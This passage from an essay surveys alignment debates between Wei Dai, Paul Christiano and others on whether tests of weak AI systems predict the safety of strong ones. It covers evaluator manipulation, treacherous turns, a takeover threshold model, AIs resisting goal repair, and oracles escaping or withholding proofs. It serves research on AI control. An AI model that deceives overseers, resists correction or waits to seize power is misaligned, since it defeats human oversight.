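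This version assumed a very powerful predictor, which would bring back Dai's worry. *Automated assistants* scales the idea down by having the program learn a person's individual steps. To answer "Will it rain tomorrow?", a weak program learns to look up its location, send that location to a weather site, and display the chance of rain the site returns. Each step is easy to predict, and Christiano thought developers could already build most of the components.

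The same post raises a problem for relying on tests of weak systems. A weak program may guess badly when it tries to imitate a person, so it is safer to train it to produce answers that people rate highly. Imitation is safer for a strong program, which might learn to get high ratings by fooling the people who give them. Builders might therefore want to switch training methods as the program improves, and tests done before the switch would be weaker evidence about the program after it. Christiano said he didn't know how to get the benefits of both methods, though he guessed that either could be made to work.

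### The reinforcement learner

The post *Problem* sets out what Christiano wanted from a reinforcement learner. The learner goes through a series of episodes and receives a numerical reward in each. It counts as human-level if its total reward is almost as high as a particular person would have earned in the same episodes. The shortfall is called regret:

regret = (the person's total reward) − (the learner's total reward)

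This definition does not require superhuman ability, and Christiano noted that builders could pose the same problem for a system that was subhuman in some respects. He also thought that a safe design based on a reinforcement learner would be widely useful, because almost any powerful AI could serve as one.

In *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, the learner's rewards come from a human overseer called Hugh. The learner usually acts unchecked, but occasionally Hugh evaluates an action, with other AIs arguing for and against it, and his verdict sets the reward. Unlike the million-year reflection, these evaluations actually happen, so builders can compare the learner's actions with Hugh's judgments of them.

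Low regret is still a weak guarantee against disaster. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the learner's regret is 20 over 10,000 episodes. The learner has done almost as well as the person on average, but a catastrophe in one episode would have added at most 1 to its regret. Christiano acknowledged this weakness in *The state of the steering problem*, where he said his solutions assume that errors are very small, or come mostly early in training, or that no small set of decisions is make-or-break. An AI that could escape its builders' control faces a make-or-break decision.

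He also proposed a way to catch a learner that could manipulate its evaluators. Builders would occasionally hold an argument in which one side had to defend an obviously false claim but had more time to think or more information than its opponent. A win for that side would reveal a flaw in the evaluation while doing little harm. The test depends on the learner trying to maximise its reward in each episode separately, because such a learner has no reason to lose on purpose and save the trick for later.

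Christiano called the design superficially plausible and said he had little idea whether it would work. But he argued, against Dai, that builders could find out by trying it.

### Why a smarter agent should be more careful

Christiano thought Dai's alien story, in which a more capable agent trusts its model too much, got the effect of intelligence backwards. If the aliens evaluate a catastrophic plan, they will give it a terrible rating, so an agent that wants high ratings has a reason to avoid such plans, and a smarter agent should be better at avoiding them.

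He made the argument in words, but it amounts to a simple inequality. Let g be what the agent gains by acting boldly instead of cautiously, p its estimate of the chance that boldness leads to catastrophe, and C the cost of the catastrophe. The agent acts boldly only if:

g > p × C

In the earlier example, where the gain is 1% and a catastrophe loses everything, the threshold is a 1% chance of catastrophe. At a 3% chance, the expected loss would be three times the gain.

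An agent that worries the aliens will rate it lower for being slow can explain that the faster plan might have ended in disaster. The aliens should care more about avoiding the disaster than about the time lost. Christiano added that the aliens don't need to recognise a catastrophic plan when they evaluate it, as long as they prefer cautious plans in general once the agent has explained the danger.

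The inequality uses the agent's own estimate of the risk, which the agent in Dai's story gets wrong. Christiano replied that he did not expect a smarter agent to "predictably" make more such errors. If Dai can foresee that an agent with a good model will trust it too soon, then an agent smarter than Dai should foresee this too and raise its estimate. This is a good answer to any kind of overconfidence that people can describe in advance, but it helps less with kinds that neither people nor the agent have thought of.

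Christiano listed four ways in which the argument could fail:

- The aliens couldn't detect a catastrophic error when they evaluated the plan.
- The cautious policy really is worse on average, in the aliens' considered judgement.
- The aliens would reject the agent's case for caution even though it was correct.
- The argument is wrong, or it is right and the agent wouldn't recognise it.

Christiano thought that aliens who missed errors or rejected good arguments would cause more straightforward problems for the design, and that these problems were worth studying anyway. *Challenges for safe AI from RL* describes the worst case, in which neither the most productive plan nor the reasoning behind it might make sense to people, and perhaps no AI that was easier to understand could make the plan safe. The overseer would then learn whether the plan was safe only by seeing what happened. Christiano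 thought this unlikely but admitted he had no compelling argument against it.

He also doubted that caution would be worse on average, unless the catastrophe was very minor. Few plans take less effort to carry out than to ask about. The agent could also study the aliens' writings and past behaviour, or ask open questions about what was most likely to go wrong in the coming week. The aliens would answer imperfectly, but they were already making the same choices imperfectly before they had an AI to help.

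### Competition and the cost of safety

Dai replied that competition could make caution the worse choice on average. If other people have similar AIs, each owner may do better by acting boldly, even though everyone would be better off if nobody had built such AIs.

Suppose ten owners each have an AI, and a bold owner gains 10% at the expense of the cautious ones. Each bold AI also adds an independent 5% chance of a catastrophe that ruins everybody. Each owner considers a 10% gain worth a 5% risk, so they all act boldly. Their advantages then cancel out, and the chance of a catastrophe is about 40%.

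Christiano answered that it depends on how much the owners gain from boldness, and guessed that boldness would be "1% cheaper or something, though probably less". With a gain of 1%, the owners in the example would choose caution. Dai thought 1% was far too low. If an AI invents an improvement to itself, a cautious overseer will want an explanation of why it is safe, in terms a person can follow. Producing the explanation and waiting for the overseer could take more time and resources than inventing the improvement did.

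Christiano replied that the overseer can ask for explanations only rarely. If the overseer asks with probability q, and an explanation takes k times the resources of the work itself, explanations increase average resource use by a fraction q × k. An explanation that takes 100 times the resources of the work adds only 1% if the overseer asks in one of every 10,000 cases. The AI behaves well in the other cases because it can't predict which ones the overseer will check.

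Dai objected that the AI still has to predict what the overseer would have decided in the cases nobody checks, which means modelling the overseer, the other AIs in the argument, and the arguments that would persuade them. Christiano disagreed, arguing that an AI with a good plan can carry it out and work out how to defend it only if someone asks. If the AI couldn't defend its best plan when asked, he argued, the design would already have failed, regardless of how much effort the checks took. He agreed that a key question was whether good plans can be justified to people.

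They also disagreed about how many moral questions an AI would need to ask. Dai expected them to come up constantly. Christiano guessed that people today, if they were trying to act on his values, would need to ask him at most about a dozen questions to achieve well over 99% of what he cared about. He thought even a billion questions would be manageable, though answering them would become a significant human occupation. The burden would be large only if moral problems multiplied much faster than technological ones.

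Christiano's 1% covers only part of what Dai was worried about. It is roughly what is lost by having an AI consult people, whatever its ability. Dai explained that an aggressive policy meant giving an AI enough computing power to become superhuman, in the hope that it would build a complete solution for its user. The cautious alternative was to keep it at a level that seemed safe. Keeping an AI weak enough to test safely could sacrifice much more than 1%, since a superhuman system might do things that a weaker one cannot do at all. Christiano saw no reason why a more powerful AI would have to be less cautious. His low figure therefore helps to show that a strong AI could keep consulting people without losing much, but it doesn't show that builders would lose little by keeping their AIs weak enough to test safely.

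The size of the productivity gap between safe and unsafe systems matters because owners can reinvest what they gain. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano estimated that systems ten times as productive as the rest of the economy would increase their share of influence by a factor of 30 to 1,000 every decade. He thought society had a good chance of handling a 10% gap but was unlikely to handle a tenfold one. With a 1% gap, people could almost wait for the problem to go away, because malicious actors who started with a tenth of the world's resources would hold only about 11% by the time the economy had grown a thousandfold.

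Dai pointed out that a small advantage can decide who makes a profit. If owners can copy AIs freely, few customers will hire one that is 99% as efficient as its rival. Christiano had noticed the same problem, but replied that a company earns these outsized profits only by trading widely, which also makes it easier to regulate. Small taxes or a legal minimum of human involvement might cancel a 1% advantage. Dai doubted that regulators could define "unsafe" or tell from outside which projects were cutting corners. Someone could also copy an AI, name themselves as its overseer and remove the checks. Christiano thought that people could evade any system of oversight, but that doing so would often cancel a 1% advantage.

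Neither Dai nor Christiano had measurements, and Christiano called his own remarks on regulation unusually wild speculation. Dai's example of the self-improving AI is a good reason to think that each careful check takes a lot of resources, and Christiano's arithmetic is a good reason to think that this needn't matter if checks are rare. But rare checks work only if the AI can already predict the overseer well and an occasional bad action is tolerable. Early in testing, builders can't assume either, so they would have to check far more often and use far more resources. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) still asked for an aligned version of each AI that is nearly as efficient as the original, and warned that people would otherwise have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment.

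### A goal made of easier questions

Christiano later conceded some weaknesses in the 2012 definition. In 2021 his research organisation, the Alignment Research Center, published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. The report included a new way to define an AI's goal, and Dai asked what was wrong with the old one. Christiano's main concern, which Dai had raised when the old definition was first proposed, was that an AI able to acquire power might not be able to reason about something so abstract. He was also somewhat concerned that the hypothetical people in the definition lived so differently from real ones that they might reach bad conclusions.

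The new definition uses questions that a dangerous AI should find easy. Some are simple predictions about people, and others are the kind of predictions about the future that any AI would need in order to seek power. A person today chooses a future person they would trust to judge for them, such as themselves a little later, living safely in the real world under the AI's protection. That person can choose someone later still, and so on, and the judgement of the last person in the chain determines how good an outcome is. People in the chain can still hand questions to a simulated reflection like the one from 2012, but the definition no longer depends on one.

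Dai objected that the chain might lead to a person in a future that the AI considers very improbable. An AI seeking power needs to predict only likely futures, so it might be bad at predicting people in a strange and unlikely one. Christiano replied that he wanted the chain to run through people very similar to those who will actually exist, and ideally indistinguishable from them. He had other reasons to avoid more alien people, who would be hard for the AI to reason about and might behave oddly. He added that the AI would reason about all these people very abstractly and could not predict their statements in detail.

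Dai also asked how anyone would get a useful opinion from the last person, who would be busy with their own life. If the builders imagined copying that person into a virtual room and describing today's situation, the copy would know that the room wasn't real. Christiano proposed asking each person only what they want from their own future, much as they would instruct their AI anyway. If the AI cannot give them what they want, for instance because it gathered too few resources earlier, that future counts as bad and the AI should aim for another.

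He did not think the strong form of this could work. The people at the end might become wiser and realise that something in their past had gone wrong. If they said so, the AI would steer towards a different future and they would never exist, so they might keep quiet. He thought that many rival ways of defining an AI's values had a worse version of the same problem, but he had no clear solution.

The revision makes it more likely that an AI will understand its goal before it becomes dangerous, and builders can check some of the predictions involved. They can ask a weak system whom a person would trust to decide for them next year, or what that person will want next month, and then see whether it was right. They can't check the final judgement in the chain this way, because the people who would make it don't exist yet and, in most of the futures the AI considers, never will.

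## Proposals that test the parts separately or avoid the black box

Dai and Christiano argued mostly about whether builders could test a black-box design as a whole. Others proposed designs whose parts builders could test one at a time, or goals that builders could understand well enough for simple tests to be convincing.

### Philosophers inside the goal

One of these designs is the team of simulated philosophers that a commenter, probably the LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov, proposed in the discussion of *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*. He thought the problem was hard mainly because of outside dangers, since people could take as long as they needed over philosophy if nobody were about to build an unsafe AI. He wanted an AI powerful enough to remove those dangers, with a goal that left the philosophy until afterwards. People would first develop brain emulation. The AI's goal would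 then be a program containing the team, and the AI would aim at whatever the team finally decided.

The design gives all the philosophy to the team, which contains no AI, so builders can test the team as they would any brain emulation. For example, they could give an emulation and the original person the same problems for a week and compare the answers. The AI does no philosophy, and the commenter hoped that people could understand its theory completely. Builders would test the dangerous AI under controlled conditions, with simpler programs in place of the team. They might tell it to lay out as many tiles as a short program specifies, where the program calculates the seventeenth prime number. A sound AI would run the program and lay out 59 tiles, but a faulty one might change the program so that it outputs a smaller number.

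Neither test needs a superhuman system. Here the builders supply the model of a human mind, whereas Dai had argued that an AI must build one before its answers reveal anything. Builders could also run the team for a while, which nobody can do with the endless reflection in Christiano's 2012 definition. At a thousand times human speed, a team would get through a century in about five weeks, so the builders could see whether its values drifted. A team that fast might be dangerous, and a century is short compared with the time the team would eventually have.

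Separate tests can miss faults that appear only when the parts work together. In the tile test, the AI can run the program to the end. In real use, it might have to gather a lot of hardware before it could run the team. Until then, it would act on guesses about what the team would say, which the tile test doesn't check.

The AI might also influence the team. Readers of Christiano's essay worried that if the people inside the definition reasoned about the AI outside, the AI could behave in ways that led them to choose an easy goal. One reader proposed a program that takes no input and never runs a copy of the outside AI, at least until the people inside know how to do so safely. But Christiano's people steer the AI by simulating it and rewarding what it does, and they couldn't do this under the reader's proposal, at least until they knew how to run the copy safely. The commenter who proposed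 the split was more concerned about a mistake in the AI's decision theory, which he thought would be harder to find.

### Protecting a goal the AI cannot yet evaluate

The commenter argued that an AI would guard a goal even before knowing what the goal requires, because it has practical reasons to do so whatever the goal turns out to be.

Suppose the team will eventually choose one of two plans, and the AI considers each equally likely. If the AI waits for the team's choice and then carries it out, it scores 0.9, losing 0.1 to the delay. If it picks a plan now, it scores 1 if it guesses right and 0 if it guesses wrong, for an average of 0.5. If someone offers to replace its goal with an instruction to carry out the first plan, the AI judges the offer by its current goal, so accepting also scores 0.5 on average. The AI therefore refuses the offer, protects the program, and gathers what it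 needs to run it.

The same reasoning applies if the program contains a mistake. Suppose the builders discover, after starting the AI, that their emulations lack some part of human sympathy. The AI's goal refers to the verdict of the team as written, so a repair would make things worse by that standard, and the AI has a reason to prevent it. The builders must find such mistakes before the AI is strong enough to resist them, or write a way to make repairs into the goal. One reader of Christiano's essay wanted the AI's initial principles to allow fundamental correction as the research inside the goal went on. Builders could test whether an AI allows correction by asking a weak one to accept a repair, though it may accept only because it can't refuse.

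### Emulation may come too late

Dai's main objection was that accurate brain emulation might arrive too late. He had once suggested waiting for it himself, but someone, possibly the researcher Carl Shulman, had argued that cruder technologies would arrive first. A rough emulation, or an AI that borrows some of the brain's methods, might be powerful without preserving any particular person's judgement. An AI that had to wait for accurate emulation would then come after the dangerous systems it was supposed to prevent. Dai found this argument fairly convincing.

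The commenter agreed that waiting was risky in many ways, but saw no other plan that might be realistic, even if people first became somewhat more intelligent. A society of emulated people might even take control without a new kind of AI. If people had not developed emulation in time, he thought it would be safer for an AI to develop it, provided this could be arranged reliably. But Dai's argument about testing would then apply again.

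Developers have since built capable language models without emulating a human brain, which fits Dai's worry. The split design is a good answer to the claim that no safe test could exist, but builders cannot use it yet because they cannot make one of its two parts.

### Raising the power of an algorithm for philosophy

Dai preferred a white-box AI partly because builders could test it gradually. They would write an algorithm for philosophy, run it with little computing power, and slowly add more. If the algorithm was sound, the quality of its philosophy should improve as computing power increased. If it wasn't, the builders could find and fix the bug while the system was still too weak to outsmart them.

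For instance, a weak version might have to find the ambiguous word in a short bad argument. A stronger one might explain the flaw in Zeno's argument that a runner can never finish a race because half of the remaining distance is always left to cover. If the algorithm were a black box, its builders would know only that an answer was bad. If they understood it, they could trace the bad answer to the step that produced it and work out whether that step would also cause trouble in harder problems.

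Dai also thought builders should put the algorithm into the AI directly, because if they taught it to a learning system, they would have to check that the system had represented the algorithm correctly and that the algorithm did not interact badly with everything else the system had learned. He was willing to call teaching the algorithm white-box too, as long as the builders looked inside the system and understood what they found.

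Nobody had an algorithm to test, but one commenter suggested that the nearest thing was "causal validity semantics", an idea from AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's early work *Creating Friendly AI*. Dai found the work largely impenetrable and asked for a translation into more modern language. Another participant replied that the work was "deprecated for a reason" and that he couldn't read it either.

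Dai argued that white-box and normative designs were harder to build than black-box ones but could eventually deserve more confidence, so people should wait for them if possible. Christiano replied that nobody had yet given any argument that such designs would work. He placed white-box designs between black-box and normative ones in how well tests could reveal their faults.

### Does an algorithm for philosophy need values?

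The commenter who had used the Repugnant Conclusion to question white-box AI also objected more generally that in decision theory, people already have some idea of what it means to do well and look for a formal theory that fits it, and that in epistemology, they already have standards for the kind of truth they want. He cited a 1974 argument by Watanabe that classification and inference require values, because whoever sorts things into kinds must first decide which of their properties matter.

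Suppose, for example, that objects have three yes-or-no properties, which are whether they are large, alive, and red. There are then 2³ = 8 kinds of object and 2⁸ = 256 possible categories, since each category either includes or excludes each kind. Any two different kinds share exactly 2⁶ = 64 of these categories. If every category counts equally, a large red animal is therefore no more like a small red animal than like a small grey stone.

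Examples don't remove the difficulty. If a teacher reveals whether five of the eight kinds belong to a category, 2³ = 8 categories still fit the answers, and each of the other three kinds is in half of them. *Magical Categories* makes a similar point with 256×256 black-and-white pictures. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures and far more ways of classifying them, and a system that classifies its training pictures correctly has no statistical guarantee of doing the same for a different type of picture.

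A philosophical algorithm has to make this kind of choice when it classifies a simulated brain as the same sort of thing as a living one or as something different. The answer depends on which property matters: the pattern of activity, the material, or something else. So the builders must either supply the answer, as in a normative AI, or have the algorithm consult human minds, as in a black box.

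Another commenter accepted some of this but still preferred the white box. He wanted a fairly simple theory of how human brains, culture, physics and logic together determine the answers to philosophical questions. He didn't expect to derive everything from pure reason, and thought that some questions, such as what is good, could be answered only by reference to human brains. The objector similarly suggested that researchers could find out which learning mechanisms people have and what each one evolved to do, and then build mechanisms that draw similar inferences.

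The objection is convincing against an algorithm that contains no values, but it doesn't remove the advantage of raising an algorithm's power slowly. An algorithm could take values from people as data and handle them by rules its builders understood. Gradual testing would then be good at finding mistakes in the rules but worse at finding mistakes in the data, because builders who don't fully understand human values can't recognise every error in a description of them.

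A later design, apparently by the philosopher June Ku, combines formal rules with data about people in roughly this way. Ku wants to extract only the standards that people appeal to when they reason about what they ought to do, and objects that Christiano's definition simulates a whole person, biases included. To guard against a mistake in the theory, Ku would have the AI show its work, and would judge that work along with the AI's solutions to unrelated philosophical problems. People could begin these checks on a weak version, but they would first need an approximation that could run, because the full design assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of human brains.

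### Fixed values first, philosophy later

One commenter proposed a hybrid of normative and metaphilosophical AI, with fixed values meant to prevent an early disaster until the AI's own philosophy took over. The same commenter suggested building several philosophical designs and looking for answers they had in common.

Builders could test the fixed part early by checking that a weak AI leaves people in control, doesn't gather more resources than a task needs, and stops when someone tells it to. The philosophical part could meanwhile answer questions without acting on its answers. If it recommended something terrible, the builders would find out before it controlled anything.

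Christiano's remarks on normative AI are a reason to doubt the first part. He called it "by far the worst" of the three approaches for testing. A mistake in the values generally leads to a treacherous turn, and the values must also work in situations that nobody anticipated. An AI told to prevent human deaths might be helpful in a laboratory but lock everyone indoors once it could.

The hybrid's fixed values need to work only for a limited time, so their requirements are less demanding than those for a full normative AI. Christiano also thought that some simple concepts, such as deference and minimal influence, might not depend much on the peculiarities of human minds. Builders could perhaps define these concepts unambiguously for the present world, then keep the world similar enough for the definitions to hold. He added that a risk-averse AI that was unsure what "good" meant might choose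 a typical good outcome over an extreme one.

A harder problem comes at the handover, when the AI's philosophy is meant to replace its fixed values. An AI normally has a reason to protect its current goal, as the split design shows, so if the fixed values are an ordinary goal, the AI has a reason to prevent the handover. The fixed part must therefore include a willingness to be replaced. Researchers call the general disposition to accept correction or shutdown *corrigibility*, and making a system corrigible is itself a difficult problem. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, which summarises two papers for the AAAI conference in January 2026, presents recent mathematical work on it.

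The first of those papers also derives lower bounds on how difficult alignment is, even in favourable conditions. In the discussion, the author argued that pretraining (the first stage of training a language model, which uses a huge collection of text) does not avoid the bounds, because even if a developer later needs only a short pointer to the right values, training must already have distinguished them from the alternatives. A commenter replied that 30 trillion tokens, the fragments of text a model learns from, amount to roughly 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and that some information is much easier to obtain than other information. If the commenter is right, a language model might acquire adequate fixed values fairly easily. That would help a hybrid through its early period, but the builders would still have to decide when its philosophy was good enough to take over.

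Dai also worried about AIs that are safe but make no progress on philosophy. If everyone had an AI that respected its owner's intentions, less reflective people could use theirs to develop dangerous technologies and stronger AIs. Others would have to keep up, leaving less time to solve the philosophical problems. A hybrid that stayed under its fixed values for decades might avoid causing an early disaster itself but still be too late to prevent one that other people caused.

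### Checking a formal goal with a mathematical oracle

A different approach is to define human values mathematically and test the definition before any AI acts on it. In a later exchange with Christiano, a commenter (probably Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of AI alignment) proposed a procedure that takes a description of a person and returns the person's values. The description could be observations of the person's behaviour or an account of how the brain works.

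She wanted a measure I(A, U) of how intelligently an agent A pursues a utility function U, a rule that scores every outcome. The procedure would look for a U under which the person's behaviour rates as highly intelligent, after allowing for limited time to think and mistaken starting beliefs.

In one of her examples, a patient starts out 90% confident that homeopathy works better than conventional medicine. The patient chooses the homeopathic pill when hurried, but follows the evidence when given time to reason about a controlled trial. A procedure that used only the hurried choices might infer that the patient values homeopathy for its own sake. One that used both situations should infer that the patient wants whichever pill works, and should therefore favor the conventional pill in a world where it works better.

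The builders could use such a case as a test. They would describe two outcomes mathematically, one where the patient takes the effective pill and one where the patient takes the other. They would then ask a mathematical oracle, an AI that only answers mathematical questions, which outcome scores higher under the extracted U. If the oracle named the second outcome, the builders would know that something was wrong without letting any system act on U.

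Kosoy admitted that this works only for simple scenarios, so U could pass every test and still recommend something horrible in a complicated world. But she thought success on simple scenarios would be much stronger evidence if there were principled reasons to believe U was correct than if the AI worked by rules of thumb. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute took a similar view of theory in its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which calls for a formal understanding of why confidence in a system is justified.

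A good theory can make a test more informative by ruling out many of the faults that the test would miss. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the theory is right. If it is, half of the attempts to write it down are sound, and 95% of those pass the test. The other half contain a mistake, and only 10% of them pass, because such a mistake usually affects simple cases too. If the theory is wrong, the resulting U still passes 90% of the time, because the people who wrote the theory had the simple cases in mind.

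Out of 100 attempts, 38 sound versions pass, as do 4 with a mistake in writing and 18 that follow a wrong theory. Passing lowers the chance of a fault from 60% to about 37%, and most of the remaining risk comes from the theory. More tests of the same kind would remove most of the writing mistakes but leave many of the wrong theories.

The main reply to Kosoy, apparently from the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, concerned this second kind of error. Nobody can tell when a procedure for extracting values has gone wrong, because there is no feedback. Builders would more or less have to solve cognitive science on the first try, including how people fall short of their own values. Taylor preferred designs that depend on short-term predictions of human behaviour, which builders can check against what people actually do.

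Kosoy agreed that testing was very hard, but thought that people could study values scientifically. If humans met cooperative aliens with unfamiliar values and biases, thousands of researchers working for generations would probably come to understand them. She expected that someone could describe that process mathematically, as others had done for the discovery of physical laws, and leave much of the psychology to an AI. But a description of values is harder to check than a physical law, which physicists can test against new measurements. The researchers could ask the aliens whether the description was right, but the aliens might be wrong about what they would think after long reflection. Christiano also doubted that people have a single fixed utility function to find. A person's wishes can conflict, change over time, and depend on the order in which they consider things.

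As Kosoy describes it, the test also needs a superintelligent oracle. She thought builders could reduce the risk of its escaping by running it on encrypted data, as Christiano had proposed. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) discusses a similar arrangement, in which a confined superintelligence supplies proofs and a separate program checks them. Its author warns that even this system could attack the checker, escape through an unintended channel, or withhold certain proofs to mislead its users. A proof checker would catch a false proof, but it could not tell whether a missing proof was too hard to find or had been withheld. So Kosoy's method lets builders test a goal before any AI pursues it, but only once they have a safe way to use another superhuman system.

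### The question-answer counterfactual interval

Tamsin Leake's design, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), uses one real event as the reference point for an AI's goal instead of extracting a utility function from behaviour. A computer generates a large random file, the "question", and sends it to a person, who thinks about it for a day and sends back another file, the "answer". The AI does nothing until the answer arrives. Its goal then depends on what the person would have answered if the question had been different.

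The first imaginary question might ask for a mathematical description of human values. The next would include the first day's answer and ask the person to improve it, and so on until an answer begins with an agreed phrase that means the work is finished. Each question can include notes and software from earlier imagined days, so the person can do years of research over many such days. The AI may estimate the answers as roughly or as precisely as is useful. It can't manipulate the person, because the person gave the real answer before the AI started.

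Leake, who also writes as carado, developed the idea at Orthogonal, a research organisation that wants to give AI a fully mathematical goal. *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023) presented QACI as the organisation's best candidate for such a goal. Leake and Persson set out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* and said they believed most of the critical details were in place.

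*Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* takes nearly the opposite position on testing from Christiano's. Leake wanted the goal to be right once the system reached a certain level of ability, even if it was wrong before then, and said builders would have to make sure the system was already past that level at launch. Builders would then learn little from observing a weak version about whether the goal was good.

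A reader asked for a more gradual approach, ideally one that let builders raise the system's ability just far enough to deal with the most urgent danger. The reader also wanted to see the method work on easier goals first, such as making as much diamond as possible. Someone replying for the project said that they had recently changed QACI to score actions instead of whole worlds, much as Christiano's U′ does. A weaker system with the right goal could then choose modest actions, such as writing advice that people could at least examine before following.

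The reply rejected the diamond exercise as harder than the real task. It is hard to define "diamond" in a way that still works if the AI's understanding of physics changes, whereas QACI only needs to identify two files. If the person in the interval really wanted diamonds, QACI would produce an AI with the same goal. This suggests a simpler test than the one the reader asked for. Builders could use a person with an easily checked aim, such as sorting a list, and see whether a weak system worked towards it.

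Finding the files is itself uncertain. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes a method that splits the world into a piece of data and everything else, then tries to find the same piece of data in other possible worlds and replace it. The paper predicts that the result will be "garbage" in the immense majority of worlds, so the method relies on the successful cases outweighing the noise. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the total weight supports the true answer and the other 99% is spread evenly over a million wrong answers. The true answer has about 10,000 times the weight of any one wrong answer. But if the failures tend to favour the same wrong answer, that answer outweighs the true one. Builders could look for such a bias in small simulated worlds, though the real world might introduce one that the simulations lacked.

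### Learning an emulation by imitation

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes a way to emulate a person before any machine can scan a whole brain. A learning system would watch one person and predict what they do, helped by recordings from the person's brain. If it learned to reproduce the process behind the person's actions, it would gradually become an emulation of them.

Brain recordings make the prediction much easier, perhaps too easy. A recording from just before an action might already contain the person's choice, so the system could predict the action without learning how the person chooses. The author would therefore widen the gap between recording and action as training went on. With a gap of a minute, the system would need to model more of what happened in between.

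An unaided imitator might need to be more capable than the person it imitates. One run of an accurate simulation of a person gives one possible action, but estimating the probability of an action that the person takes once in a thousand times, to within about 10%, would take around 100,000 runs. Yudkowsky has compared a strong imitator to an alien actress, who must understand a character better than the character does and may have quite different aims. One proposed solution is to give the learner so much information that the person's next action is nearly certain. Predicting the action then takes no more work than simulating it.

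For testing, the post mainly suggests training a system from scratch instead of adapting a large existing model. The system would then probably not begin much smarter than a human, even if the other precautions were inadequate. The author expects "multiple tries", as long as the system's abilities do not extend much further than its alignment. Builders could compare the system's predictions with what the person being emulated does, which would give them the feedback that Taylor found missing from value extraction. A partly finished emulation would still have to be corrigible, so that it helped complete the copy instead of acting on an inaccurate one.

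A commenter, almost certainly Dai, doubted that the imitation would remain accurate in unfamiliar situations, a well-known problem for machine learning. The author replied that learning systems were rapidly improving at this in practice and that researchers were starting to understand why. Dai also worried that power might corrupt even a faithful copy. The author suggested choosing the first people carefully, emulating more than ten of them once the technology was well tested, and letting them enforce rules on one another.

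The method would also give up much of the ability that developers already get from large models. The author guessed that the loss would be more than a constant factor, growing as competing systems improved. That is far more than the 1% Christiano had in mind for his own designs. The author's preferred route also relies on a pause in more dangerous AI research. During the pause, emulations running at high speed could work on making themselves more capable without losing their values.

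In a note added to the post, the author said the biggest obstacle was keeping the outside world out of the training. If the person's actions depend on news, conversations or anything else missing from the recordings, the system also has to predict those things, and it may become a powerful model of the world instead of a copy of one mind. The training would need a very carefully constructed environment, and the author did not know how difficult that would be in practice.

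## Does good behaviour in a weak system predict good behaviour in a strong one?

All the designs described so far eventually require builders to trust a system stronger than any they have tested. Whether that is reasonable depends on why the weaker versions behaved well. A weak system may want something its builders would not allow, know that they are testing it, and behave well so that they will let it continue. Or it may sincerely try to serve its overseer, and do so well in every situation it has met, but misunderstand the overseer in a way that none of those situations exposed.

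A system that pretends to behave well can pass the same tests as a sincere one whose good behaviour might not carry over to new situations, but builders would have to look for the two faults differently. A pretender chooses its answers to pass, so more questions of the same kind won't expose it. Builders might find traces of a plan in its reasoning, or catch it acting differently when it believes nobody is watching. A sincere system has no such plan, acts the same when unwatched, and would help with any test its builders suggested. To find its fault, builders need to put it in situations unlike those it has already handled, and some of the situations that matter may arise only for a much stronger system.

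### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the danger that an AI might only pretend to be safe, which he called the treacherous turn. In his story, researchers study an AI in a closed environment, where it cooperates and shows good judgement. After some adjustments, its results are as good as they could be, and the researchers let it out. Making the AI smarter also makes it safer up to a certain point, so people learn from experience to trust smarter systems. Continuing to trust them past that point leads to disaster, because the AI had been cooperating only while it was weak.

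To do this, a system has to recognise a test, care about what happens afterwards, and hide its aim from people who are looking for it. It also has to be patient. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and continued obedience at b. It attempts a takeover only if:

p > b

Suppose a system disobeys only when its chance of success, p, is greater than b, the value it places on obedience. A system with b = 0.005 would disobey at a 1% chance of success, and its builders would probably stop it and learn from the attempt. A system with b = 0.3 would obey until its chance of success rose above 30%. Some researchers hope that reckless systems will reveal the problem early. But a system that expects to become stronger has a reason to value obedience more highly, because obeying now preserves its chance of a better opportunity later.

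### Which danger each side had in mind

In the discussion of *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, Christiano said he could not see how the argument against relying on tests worked without a treacherous turn. He agreed that some problems appear only in stronger systems, but thought the main question was whether builders could fix them while working with those systems.

Christiano illustrated this with a bug he chose to be severe. A malicious answer can take over the computer that displays it and give a high reward to the AI that wrote it, and the easiest way to do this is to release a destructive program as intelligent as that AI. Christiano thought even this need not be catastrophic. Slightly weaker systems would have helped design the computer's defences and would probably notice the flaw. A similarly intelligent system, allowed to report only whether an answer might be an attack, could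 check each answer before anyone opened it. If the program still escaped, it would not be much smarter than the other AIs in the world, which people would already be controlling successfully.

These defences fail if the other AIs have also been pretending, since they might then help the attacker. Christiano saw no reason to expect this from his reinforcement learner.

Dai worried mainly about honest mistakes rather than pretence, since the agent in his alien story sincerely overestimates how well it understands its overseer. Christiano replied that a smarter agent should make fewer mistakes of this kind.

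That reply assumes that the agent really aims for the overseer's approval on reflection. Training might instead produce a different aim that has merely led to similar behaviour so far. Suppose an assistant has learned to leave people satisfied with its explanations. While people can follow the explanations, it behaves much as it would if it aimed to do what they would endorse. Once its plans become too complicated to follow, it can satisfy people with its explanation of a plan they would reject on reflection. Doing so serves the assistant's aim, so more intelligence won't correct it. The assistant also never pretended to have a different aim, so Dai's worry still applies in this form without a treacherous turn. But the assistant might later realise that its builders would want to change its aim, which would give it a reason to start pretending.

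### Before and after

The modern dispute is about whether evidence from weak systems carries over to strong ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such evidence cannot be relied on. In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they distinguish the period before an AI could kill its makers or resist correction from the period after. They say researchers have to align the AI in the first period, and the alignment has to hold in the second, under conditions in which nobody could test it thoroughly.

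They compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. His colleagues could first make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abused his power. But the townspeople could still beat him up and take the job away, so his colleagues would learn little from his conduct there about what he would do with an army. Bob might have behaved well only while waiting for his chance, or he might have been sincere and changed once he had real power.

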